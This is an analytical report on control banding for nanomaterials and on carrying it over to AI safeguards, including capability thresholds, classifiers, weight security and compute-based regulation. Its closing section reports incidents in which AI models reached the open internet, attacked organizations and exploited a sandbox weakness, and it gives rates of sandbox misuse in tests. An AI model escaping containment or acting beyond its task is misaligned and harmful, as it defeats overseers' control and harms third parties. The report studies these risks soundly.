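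The final account is a 2019 journal article by Zalk, Paik and Chase, *A Quantitative Validation of the Control Banding Nanotool*. It covers 28 activities at two research institutions and reports that the recommended controls were sufficient in all of them to keep exposure within established limits or background levels. The total of 28 is hard to reconcile with other counts. The presentation's figures add up to 43 activities, and IOHA (2025), in a report on its 2018 control banding workshop, mentions 30 operations at Livermore alone.

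Even if the 28 activities were a random sample, 28 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The sample was probably not random, and all the activities came from well-equipped research laboratories, so the result may not apply to a small company with an old fume hood.

The tool is most likely to endanger workers when it recommends less protection than a hygienist would, and the Livermore figures also suggest that few of these cases were sampled. The presentation describes 36 operations, with 22 activities assessed. If the 22 came from those 36, the hygienists took air samples at all nine operations where the tool was stricter than the existing control, but at only one of the six where it was weaker.

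It also matters which controls were running during sampling. Suppose a laboratory works under general ventilation, the tool recommends a fume hood, and the counter reads no higher than background. The hood would protect workers, but the general ventilation already does, so the measurement gives no reason to buy the hood. To test the tool's choice properly, a hygienist would have to sample the task with the recommended control and again with the next weaker one.

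In one example from Livermore, workers weighed carbon nanotubes and mixed them into liquid, a task for which the tool required containment. Filters inside the fume hood, elsewhere in the room and in the breathing zone collected no detectable elemental carbon. The hygienists concluded that general ventilation would have been adequate, but recommended a fume hood because of the uncertainty about nanotubes and how to measure them. In their presentation, the developers counted these results as support for the tool's risk level, although its recommendation was one level above the hygienists' and two above what the samples indicated.

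In another example, hygienists counted particles while workers stretched nanotube samples until they broke. The count did not rise during the test, but it had roughly tripled earlier, when the workers put the nanotubes into the enclosure. The tool had recommended a fume hood, and in this case the increase supported that recommendation.

According to Zalk and colleagues, drug companies often test equipment by running a process with a harmless powder, such as lactose, and measuring how much escapes. Laboratories can detect lactose reliably, and it is rare in workplace air, so background levels interfere little with the measurement. Nobody has to handle the dangerous compound during the test.

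Chase, a Livermore hygienist and co-author of the 2019 article, told the 2018 workshop that users could rely on the tool without exposure limits or toxicity data. The air samples support part of that claim. If a worker breathes no more particles than the background air contains, the precaution is working, however toxic the powder is. But every measurement method has a detection limit, and a very potent material could do harm below it. The size charts in the presentation start at 11.5 nanometres, so they leave out anything smaller.

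Air samples also cannot show whether the severity score was right. If points for unknown toxicity move a task from a fume hood to a glove box, a clean air sample from the glove box would look the same whether the powder was toxic or harmless.

*A Quantitative Validation of the Control Banding Nanotool* calls its data an "independent quantitative validation". That description fits the third-party sampling at Berkeley better than the article as a whole, because all three authors worked at Livermore and two of them, Zalk and Paik, had built the tool.

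### Eight tools applied to six materials

Dunn and colleagues at NIOSH, who had no part in building the CB Nanotool, applied all eight tools then available for nanomaterials to the same hypothetical workplace. One to five workers handled about 50 grams of dry powder a day, for up to four hours, five days a week. The team varied only the material, which was amorphous silica, titanium dioxide, single-walled carbon nanotubes, silver, graphene (sheets of carbon a few atoms thick) or nanocellulose.

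The European Commission's 2014 guidance for employers bases its hazard rating on whether particles persist in the body and whether they are fibres. NanoSafer, a Danish web tool for powders, calculates a hazard score from physical data and the safety data sheet, then models how dust spreads through a room.

The table puts the results on a common scale, where 2 means a fume hood or other local exhaust, 3 means containment, and 4 means specialist advice or specially designed measures. The last row shows the level that would match exposure limits proposed by expert bodies.

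| Tool | Silica | Titanium dioxide | Carbon nanotubes | Silver | Graphene | Nanocellulose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB Nanotool | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| NanoSafer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| European Commission guidance | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| GoodNanoGuide | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| ANSES | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| ISO | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Proposed exposure limits | 2 | 2 | 2 to 3 | 4 | No limit found | Not compared |

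The other two tools do not recommend a control. The Swiss Precautionary Matrix called for precautions with all six materials. Stoffenmanager Nano gave high priority to silica, nanotubes, graphene and nanocellulose, and medium priority to titanium dioxide and silver after accounting for how long and how often the task was done.

The article's text and tables do not match in two places. For the CB Nanotool, the text puts graphene at level 2, but the tables put it at RL3, which is also the result of applying the tool's grid to the published scores of 60 and 72.5. For NanoSafer, silica needs the second-highest level of control according to the text, but a much lower level according to the tables. The table above uses the values in the article's tables.

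No tool recommended less than local exhaust for any of the materials, but the tools often disagreed about which material was more dangerous. The CB Nanotool and NanoSafer required stricter controls for titanium dioxide than for silica. The European Commission's guidance and the GoodNanoGuide required stricter controls for silica, and Stoffenmanager Nano also gave silica the higher priority.

The disagreement over silica came partly from the hazard information entered into each tool. Dunn and colleagues entered nanoscale silica as not carcinogenic in the CB Nanotool and its hazards as unknown in Stoffenmanager Nano, while in ISO's method they used database entries that put it in the highest band for cancer. Even a careful team at a government institute described the same powder in three different ways, because each tool requires different information and refers users to different sources.

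The effect of the rule for unknowns is clearer for graphene, because nobody had published a measurement of its dustiness. The CB Nanotool gave unknown dustiness 22.5 of 30 points, which led to a probability score of 72.5 and a recommendation of containment. The Commission's guidance has no option for "unknown", so Dunn and colleagues entered "high", and for NanoSafer they used the same high value as for carbon nanotubes. Both tools put graphene in their top level. If the CB Nanotool had given unknown dustiness the full 30 points, the probability score would have been 80 and graphene would have been in its top level too, RL4.

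For carbon nanotubes, a measurement made the precautions stricter. Almost a third of the nanotube powder became fine airborne dust in a laboratory test, which counts as high dustiness and brought the probability score to 80. With the dustiness unknown, it would have been 72.5, and the tool would have recommended containment instead of specialist advice. (The test disperses powder more violently than the European standard methods do, so it may have exaggerated the dustiness.)

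Users can also answer "unknown" when the information is available. Dunn and colleagues describe the titanium dioxide particles as 20 nanometres across, but their answers for the CB Nanotool give the diameter as "unknown". Entering the correct diameter would have lowered the severity score by 2.5 points, too little to change the band.

The ANSES and ISO results reflect missing data as well as evidence of harm. In ISO's method, no entry for carbon nanotubes, silver or graphene reached the top hazard band, and the worst entry for graphene was band B, a slight hazard. The default for missing information raised their overall bands further. Dunn and colleagues advise users to compare results from more than one tool. But a cautious user who always followed the strictest result would get the ANSES or ISO one, which in this workplace was the same for every powder.

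### Comparison with proposed exposure limits

Dunn and colleagues also compared the recommendations with non-binding exposure limits that various bodies had proposed for four of the materials. To make the comparison, they assumed that specialist measures keep the concentration in the air below 1 microgram per cubic metre, containment keeps it between 1 and 10, and fume hoods or other local exhaust keep it between 10 and 1,000.

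On this scale, the CB Nanotool was at least as strict as the proposed limit for three of the four materials. For silver, the proposed limit is below 1 microgram, which calls for specialist measures, but the tool recommended only containment. It did so even though it had added points for nearly every question about the toxicity of nanoscale silver, because the answers were unknown. Adding points for missing answers therefore does not guarantee that the recommendation will be strict enough.

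The article says that NanoSafer was at least as strict as the limits for all four materials, but its own table puts silver under containment for NanoSafer too, which would give it the same shortfall as the CB Nanotool.

The four stricter tools always recommended controls at least as protective as the limits required, and often much more so. For silica, all four recommended specialist measures, although the proposed limit required only a fume hood or other local exhaust. The CB Nanotool recommended the level of control that the silica limit required, and one level higher than the titanium dioxide limit required. Its recommendations were closer to the limits overall, but one was too lenient.

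This is a better test than agreement with a hygienist, because the limits rest on a detailed analysis of toxicity studies. But the proposed limits for carbon nanotubes alone differ by a factor of 100 or more. Dunn and colleagues caution that nobody has fully validated the assumed link between equipment and air concentrations, and Jones and Nicas found that workplaces often missed similar targets under COSHH Essentials. Most importantly, the comparison is possible only for materials that toxicologists have studied enough to propose a limit. Graphene, the material that most resembled an unknown, had no proposed limit and so could not be included.

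### Tests by other researchers

In *A comparison of control banding tools for nanomaterials*, Sánchez Jiménez and colleagues varied the inputs to the CB Nanotool, NanoSafer, Stoffenmanager Nano and the Precautionary Matrix to see how the results changed. They also compared the tools with experimental data. Hazard and exposure ratings differed between the tools and from the data.

Dunn and colleagues report that the exposure measurements covered only one nanomaterial, a clay called cloisite that manufacturers add to plastics. When workers weighed the clay, there were fewer airborne particles than three of the tools had indicated, but there were more when they extruded it, forcing the hot mixture of clay and plastic through a die. The second result is more worrying because it means the tools underestimated how many particles the process released. But heated plastic also gives off particles,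 so the clay may not have been the source.

The Dutch public health institute RIVM (2018) calls the CB Nanotool "relatively crude" and notes that most tools for nanomaterials do not estimate exposure as a concentration. This makes them hard to test against measurements. If a hygienist measures 50 micrograms per cubic metre, a prediction of 5 is wrong, but a prediction of "likely" exposure is compatible with almost any reading.

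The OECD examined a wider set of exposure models in a joint project reported in 2021. Its researchers listed the available models, checked how easily users could find the required information, and varied the inputs to see which ones affected the result most. Another part of the project compared the models' output with measurements, separately for workers and consumers. This comparison is useful because a model's output can change in a reasonable way with every input and still be wrong about the concentration in the air.

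Later users have relied on the developers' own validation. *Occupational Exposure to Ultrafine Particles in Metal Additive Manufacturing* (2021) and its follow-up, *Occupational Exposure to Incidental Nanomaterials in Metal Additive Manufacturing*, both applied the CB Nanotool to metal 3D printing and mention that its developers had validated it. But the 2019 validation article concerned engineered nanomaterials in research laboratories, while 3D printing releases nanoparticles as an unintended by-product.

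In a 2025 review of the field, Rasmussen and colleagues agreed with NIOSH that the tools appeared protective, but said that validating them would still take more workplace measurements, more inhalation studies and more exposure limits that regulators accept.

### Did the unknown materials prove as hazardous as their scores?

None of these studies checked whether the 75% rule and the worst-case defaults were too strict, too lenient or about right for properties that users scored as unknown and toxicologists later studied. A rough check is possible for a few materials that researchers have studied since 2008.

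Carbon nanotubes are the best candidate, because the 2008 trial included them with every health effect entered as unknown. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified one type, a stiff multi-walled nanotube called MWCNT-7, as possibly carcinogenic to humans. It found too little evidence to classify single-walled nanotubes or the other multi-walled types.

The nanotubes in the 2008 trial were 1 to 10 nanometres thick and had a severity score of 60. For nanotubes that IARC did not classify, the entry for cancer would still be "unknown" and the score would not change. Changing the entry to "yes" would raise the score by less than 2 points and would not change the severity band.

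MWCNT-7 itself is a harder case. Its tubes are mostly more than 40 nanometres thick, so they get no points for diameter. With the other answers from the 2008 trial unchanged, the scores would be:

| Type of nanotube | Cancer unknown | Cancer entered as "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 nanometres thick | 60, high | 61.9, high |
| More than 40 nanometres thick | 50, medium | 51.9, high |

For a task with a "likely" probability of exposure, the 75% rule would have required only a fume hood for the thick nanotubes before the cancer finding, and containment afterwards. This was slightly too lenient. Giving every unknown full points would have produced a score of 60 and required containment from the start. The ANSES tree would also have been strict from the start for any of the tubes longer than 5 micrometres, because it puts long, persistent fibres in its highest band even without a cancer study.

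The example also shows a weakness unrelated to unknowns. The tool gives thinner particles more points because they are more likely to settle in the airways, yet the only nanotube that IARC singled out is a thick one. Stiffness probably matters, since a stiff tube behaves more like an asbestos fibre than a thin tube that curls up does, but the form has no question about it.

Titanium dioxide is less useful as a test because IARC had already classified it as possibly carcinogenic in 2006, and Paik and colleagues named it in 2008 as one of the very few nanomaterials identified as a potential carcinogen. Its later history shows that a "yes" can remain in dispute. The European Union classified some titanium dioxide powders as suspected carcinogens when inhaled, but a court annulled this in 2022, and the EU's highest court upheld the annulment in August 2025. IARC's classification still stands.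 A user who relied on IARC would enter "yes" in the CB Nanotool and get 6 points, while one who relied on the EU's list might enter "unknown" and get 4.5.

Animal studies allow a similar check on the ANSES and ISO defaults. Dunn and colleagues looked for experiments in which rats had repeatedly inhaled nanoscale silica, titanium dioxide, silver or multi-walled carbon nanotubes. Each material caused harm at concentrations below 20 milligrams per cubic metre, which corresponds to hazard band D, a serious hazard. The two tools had put all four in band E. For silver, where the default had filled gaps in the data, band E was one band stricter than this evidence required. In ISO's matrix, band D would have meant full containment without the specialist review. However, the rat studies covered damage from repeated exposure, and a cancer study could still justify band E.

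These few cases suggest that the assumptions were not wildly wrong, but they cannot show how often an unknown material turns out to be harmful. Toxicologists chose to study carbon nanotubes because they looked like asbestos, and silver and titanium dioxide because industry uses large amounts of both. A powder that nobody suspects and few people use is less likely to be tested.

To test the tools properly, researchers would list nanomaterials that have no toxicity data, record the hazard band each tool assigns them, and choose some at random. Toxicologists who had not seen the bands would then carry out 90-day inhalation studies on the chosen materials. The results would show how many materials each tool had placed in too low a band and how many in too high a band. If a tool underestimated none of 30 materials, the researchers could be fairly confident that it underestimates fewer than one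 in ten. The obstacle is the cost of the animal studies. Rasmussen and colleagues report that many nanomaterials still lack 90-day inhalation studies that meet OECD standards, which is also why the tools' users have to enter "unknown" so often.

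## The case for treating untested AI capabilities as a risk

AI developers also have to choose precautions before the evidence is complete. A new system may have an uncharacterized capability, an ability that testing has neither shown nor ruled out. In 2025 the developers Anthropic and OpenAI applied stronger safeguards to new systems without having established that the systems were dangerous enough to need them. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States sort AI systems by the amount of computation used to train them, which a developer knows before it can test the finished system.

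### Capability thresholds and safeguards

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the laboratory biosafety levels that Merck had also used for its drug categories.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) applied from May 2025 to February 2026. It set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company had to strengthen its safeguards. Deployment safeguards limit what users can do with a model. Security safeguards protect its weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's restrictions.

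| Capability threshold in version 2.2 | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| CBRN-3: significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them | ASL-3 deployment and security |
| CBRN-4: substantially help a state programme with moderate resources to develop such weapons | ASL-4 deployment and security expected |
| AI R&D-4: fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the company has made the risks from misaligned goals acceptable |
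| AI R&D-5: dramatically accelerate the scaling of AI | At least ASL-4 security, with a written case expected |

A threshold resembles the boundary between two hazard bands, and an ASL resembles a control band. The policy had no exposure axis, but the safeguards it required depended on who had access. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), safeguards on models open to the general public had to withstand determined attacks by testers, while access controls and monitoring together were enough for employees and trusted users.

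Anthropic first compared each new model with the last one it had tested thoroughly. It required further testing only if the new model had at least four times the effective compute (training computation adjusted for efficiency) or six months of other improvements had accumulated. A slightly improved model therefore kept its predecessor's rating, much as some tools start a nanomaterial in the hazard band of its parent material.

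A more advanced model needed a full assessment. Under the policy, if Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", then apply ASL-3 and check that ASL-4 was unnecessary. An unresolved question moved the model up one level. This is closer to the single-band steps in the ANSES tree than to a worst-case default, which would have moved the model to the highest level.

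The rule covered only the listed capabilities. Version 2.2 had no threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic thought they might require stronger safeguards and promised to keep assessing them. Anthropic left out persuasion because it did not yet understand the risk well enough. So no precaution applied automatically in the areas where there was least agreement about what would count as dangerous. The current policy has four kinds of threshold and still has none for cyberattacks, although Anthropic tests its models for the ability to carry them out.

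### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explained that the company had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required them. Anthropic had shown that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but it expected later models to come closer to the threshold and had started preparing the safeguards early.

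The concern was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the deployment safeguards covered only these. Separate AI models, called classifiers, scanned users' requests and Claude's answers as they appeared and blocked a narrow range of weapons-related information. Anthropic did not try to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. It also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, or ways of getting around the restrictions. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including a rule that two people had to authorize access.

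Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate requests and moderately raise the cost of running the model. It said it might relax the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The company called the decision proactive, but its policy required the safeguards for any model it had not shown to be far enough below the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracked three areas of dangerous capability and required safeguards before release for any system rated "High" in one of them. In biology, a system was rated High if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it lacked "definitive evidence" that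 the system could do this but had decided to treat it as High as a precaution. It soon did the same for gpt-5-thinking, a model in the GPT-5 family (OpenAI, *GPT-5*).

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis, found that the agent performed about as well as earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, so the new rating did not follow from a clear jump in scores. The analysis also noted that this was the first time OpenAI's case for safety depended on its safeguards. Until then, the company could argue that its systems were not capable enough to be dangerous.

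In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, praised OpenAI for choosing the High rating without waiting for definitive evidence. It recommended the decision as a model for other developers.

Both companies had run many tests on their systems, so they understood them better than one understands an untested powder, and the results were worrying enough to make a dangerous capability plausible. The cases are good evidence that developers can act on an unresolved question about one specific danger, but weaker evidence for treating every untested capability as a hazard.

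### Anthropic's current rule

As Anthropic's models improved, the company found it harder to rule out that they had reached its thresholds. In 2025 it could rule out both AI research thresholds by showing that a model failed a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but said this conclusion depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. The company published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, and the report was similar to the written case that the threshold would have required.

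Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still in force when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. It no longer contains the general rule that a model counts as past a threshold unless the company can show otherwise.

It also replaces most of the fixed lists of future safeguards, which Anthropic had found "overly rigid", with a description of the argument a developer should be able to make. For example, a developer whose model could help novices make biological weapons should argue convincingly that neither its users nor people who steal the weights will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This makes the approach less like COSHH Essentials, which names the equipment to install, and more like NIOSH's exposure bands, which set a target. A hygienist can measure whether the air meets NIOSH's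 target, but people may disagree about whether an argument is strong enough. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and would like third parties to judge the arguments.

Anthropic also stopped promising to meet all of these standards on its own. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful competitors continued. The policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. These changes weaken the link between a threshold and a guaranteed precaution, which is central to control banding.

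Uncertainty still counts under the new policy, but through the wording of individual thresholds. The threshold for misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) applies once it is "plausible" that such systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A simple argument may be enough to rule out the risk at first, but developers need more evidence as ruling it out becomes harder.

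The wording of a threshold can also matter more than any test result. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published assessment of that model, Anthropic noted that the misalignment threshold is similar in spirit to AI R&D-4 but would probably include several past models. Those models would meet the threshold because the company had changed its definition.

In biology, Anthropic has continued to act on capabilities that it cannot rule out. It was "hard to be confident", Anthropic said, whether Mythos Preview could significantly help novices make known biological or chemical weapons, but the company applied classifiers and access controls anyway. It assumed that a later model, Mythos 5, could give this help. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach the company's higher threshold, which covers help with novel weapons, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier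 models.

In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to its increased uncertainty after recent incidents. This is similar to adding points for an unknown, with the advantage that readers can see why the rating rose, which they cannot see from a CB Nanotool total.

### A threshold met by expectation

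In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold for the automation of AI research, based on what it expected to happen. Under version 3.4, a company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. For the second condition, Anthropic has to "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress.

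Doubling the rate of progress here means making two normal years' gains in one year. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computation and make their methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would therefore give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year, not an 18-fold one. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so hiring more staff or buying more chips would not be enough. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

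Anthropic announced its decision in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred.

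In a filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall pace of its work, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, although it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the card assessed one model and the filing was forward-looking.

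Companies have good reason to consider expectations in their safety decisions, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after researchers have built the faster-improving models. As Zinner points out, a company that waits for those scores may decide too late. Hygienists who measure the air before choosing a control run the same risk.

But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because the filing does not identify the future models or give a date or the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw an unredacted version of an earlier risk report and calculated from its figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. On the ninefold baseline above, that would mean about a 76-fold gain in a year instead of 81-fold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant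 researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. Small differences near a boundary can change the category, as in the CB Nanotool.

The precautions for this threshold are also less complete than those for a high control band. A laboratory that needs containment can buy a glove box, but Anthropic still has to invent some of the controls this threshold calls for. It plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' goals. When it filed the amendment, it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

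### Sorting by training compute

Some laws use a proxy that is available even earlier. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training a model. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer can calculate this before training starts, when there is no finished model to test.

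The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model in this example would fall just below that threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Models above the threshold count as posing systemic risk unless the developer rebuts the presumption. Their developers must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

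To rebut the presumption, a developer has to give well-supported reasons why its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may reject them. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact. Compute therefore determines a model's starting category, and evidence can move the model in either direction.

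California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶ operations. California's fullest requirements apply to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess dangerous capabilities. Developers have no equivalent right in California to leave the category by showing that a particular model is harmless. But the obligations mostly concern publishing and reporting, so a mistaken classification does less harm than an unnecessary ban on release would.

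GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes developers' own policies, such as Anthropic's, as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. A compute threshold determines which models or developers the rules cover, and capability assessments then help to set the safeguards.

Compute is a rougher guide than a capability test, and the same amount of it produces a more capable model as training methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, as in the calculation above, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train can be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁴. The newer model would fall well below the EU's threshold despite having the same capabilities. Compute is useful for deciding which models to examine first, but a model below the threshold may still be dangerous.

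### The argument for borrowing from control banding

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply control banding to AI, but Andrew Maynard, who proposed the method for nanomaterials in 2007, has written about nanotechnology's lessons for AI. In a 2023 commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology*, he and Sean Dudley discuss what newer technologies can learn from nanotechnology's history, and their advice is mainly about cooperation between developers, governments and the public.

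The case for applying control banding to AI has to rest on what the two problems share. Developers cannot list everything a new model might be able to do, but they have a fairly small set of controls. They can restrict access, filter requests and answers, monitor use, protect the weights or delay release. Control banding works for chemicals because there, too, a small set of controls covers hazards that are not fully known.

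Some AI safeguards also work without any knowledge of the hazard. One of the ASL-3 controls limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A thief could copy 1 terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second, but would need more than 11 days at 1 megabyte per second, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit works equally well whether the model's most dangerous skill is biology or hacking, just as a glove box contains an untested powder whether or not it turns out to be toxic.

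Acting early matters because the developer may be unable to undo the harm. It cannot recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them, but it can switch off a classifier that proves unnecessary. The earlier comparison of a fume hood with a glove box applies here too, so a precaution can be worthwhile even if the dangerous capability is probably absent.

Safeguards also take time to build. Anthropic said that applying ASL-3 early let it develop and test the protections before it needed them. Doing so also let the company release Opus 4 while it continued to investigate the model's capabilities. A rule that required a definite answer about those capabilities first would have forced the company to delay the release or rush the tests. Anthropic had found in 2024 that testing every three months led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

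Responsibility is another argument for a strict default. The developer has the best access to the model and profits from releasing it, while a biological attack would mostly harm other people. Without a strict default, outsiders would have to prove that a model is dangerous, often without being able to test it properly. A strict default instead requires the developer, which is best able to reduce the uncertainty, to keep safeguards in place until it has good evidence that they are unnecessary.

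The default can also give the developer a financial reason to test. Suppose unnecessary safeguards cost $5 million a year, and a $1 million test could show that a model does not need them. The expected savings in the first year exceed the cost of the test if it has more than a 20% chance of clearing the model. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, the company already had to treat the model as past the capability threshold, so a bad result would not have made the precautions for that threshold any stricter. In the CB Nanotool, a bad result can lead to stricter precautions because it scores more points than an unknown.

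The financial incentive may be weak in practice once the safeguards are running. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that it may analyse a threshold in less detail if it has put the necessary safeguards in place. That is reasonable while the safeguards work, but if someone defeats them, the company will need to know how dangerous the model is, and it may have stopped trying to find out. Another difficulty is that the incentive depends on tests that can reliably clear a model.

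### Adding up the areas or taking the worst one

A developer that borrows the CB Nanotool's treatment of unknowns should not also borrow its method of adding the scores. In an invented example, a form covers five capability areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, automated AI research and escape from human control. Each area scores 20 points if testers have confirmed a dangerous capability, 0 if they have ruled it out and 15 if it is unknown.

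The table compares the total with the score for the worst area. It uses the Nanotool's boundaries, so up to 25% of the available points is low, up to 50% is medium, up to 75% is high and anything above that is very high.

| Invented AI system | Total out of 100 | Band from the total | Worst area out of 20 | Band from the worst area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five absent | 0 | Low | 0 | Low |
| One unknown, four absent | 15 | Low | 15 | High |
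| **One confirmed, four absent** | **20** | **Low** | **20** | **Very high** |
| Two confirmed, three absent | 40 | Medium | 20 | Very high |
| Five unknown | 75 | High | 15 | High |
| One confirmed, four unknown | 80 | Very high | 20 | Very high |

If testers confirmed that a system can help novices make biological weapons but ruled out danger in the other four areas, adding the scores would give it 20 points and put it in the low band. A completely untested system would get 75 points and land in the high band. This is a problem because being bad at hacking does not make a system less useful to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The CB Nanotool has the same problem, giving a confirmed carcinogen a low score.

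Banding each system by its worst area puts the one with a confirmed danger in the top band and the untested one a band below. A lack of testing is still a reason for caution, but it no longer ranks a system above one with a proven hazard.

The drawback of using the worst-area score is that the developer gains less from testing. Suppose all five areas start as unknown and the developer clears them one at a time. The total falls by 15 each time, from 75 to 0. The worst-area score stays at 15 until the developer clears the last area, so the first four good results would not allow it to relax any controls.

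A better design would set safeguards separately for each area where possible. A developer that had ruled out dangerous biological capabilities could remove its biology classifier while keeping its restrictions on hacking. It would use the highest-risk area to set only the safeguards that protect against several dangers at once, such as security for the weights. Anthropic's 2025 policy worked roughly this way and never added scores across areas. Its CBRN-3 threshold required stronger deployment and security safeguards, while AI R&D-4 required stronger security and a written case.

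Both scoring methods can miss a danger that comes from a combination of abilities. Testers might rate a system's moderate skill at hacking and moderate skill at working unsupervised as each harmless and enter 0 for both, even though together they could let the system break into a network and stay there unnoticed. The form would need a separate entry for that combination. Anthropic's current threshold for misaligned AI, for example, combines how much people rely on a system, what it has access to, and how well it can act on its own and conceal what it is doing.

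## Objections to applying the method to AI

Most objections to applying control banding to AI are based on differences between AI systems and powders. If those differences affect whether the method works, better scoring would not fix it. Several accidents in 2026 provide evidence about these objections.

### A capable system may defeat its containment

Control banding may not transfer to AI because the unknown abilities of an AI system may include the ability to escape containment. A hygienist can choose a glove box without knowing whether a powder is toxic, since a toxic powder is no harder to contain than a harmless one.

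Developers usually confine AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, by the Anthropic researchers O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), points out that insecure sandboxes matter more as models improve, because a better model finds more ways out and can do more serious things once outside.

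In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Anthropic said Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations. In another case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

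Not all of these cases show a model defeating a barrier. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic later found a fourth incident of its own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in all four, a misconfiguration had left Claude connected to the open internet, although its instructions described a simulation with no connection. This is closer to leaving a glove box open than to a powder eating through the glove. Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates the objection more clearly. While an outside partner was testing it, the model exploited a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

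Whether a model escapes containment depends on how likely it is to try as well as on its skill. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Anthropic's tests of several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 is the most capable of the three, so misuse of the weak sandbox did not rise with capability.

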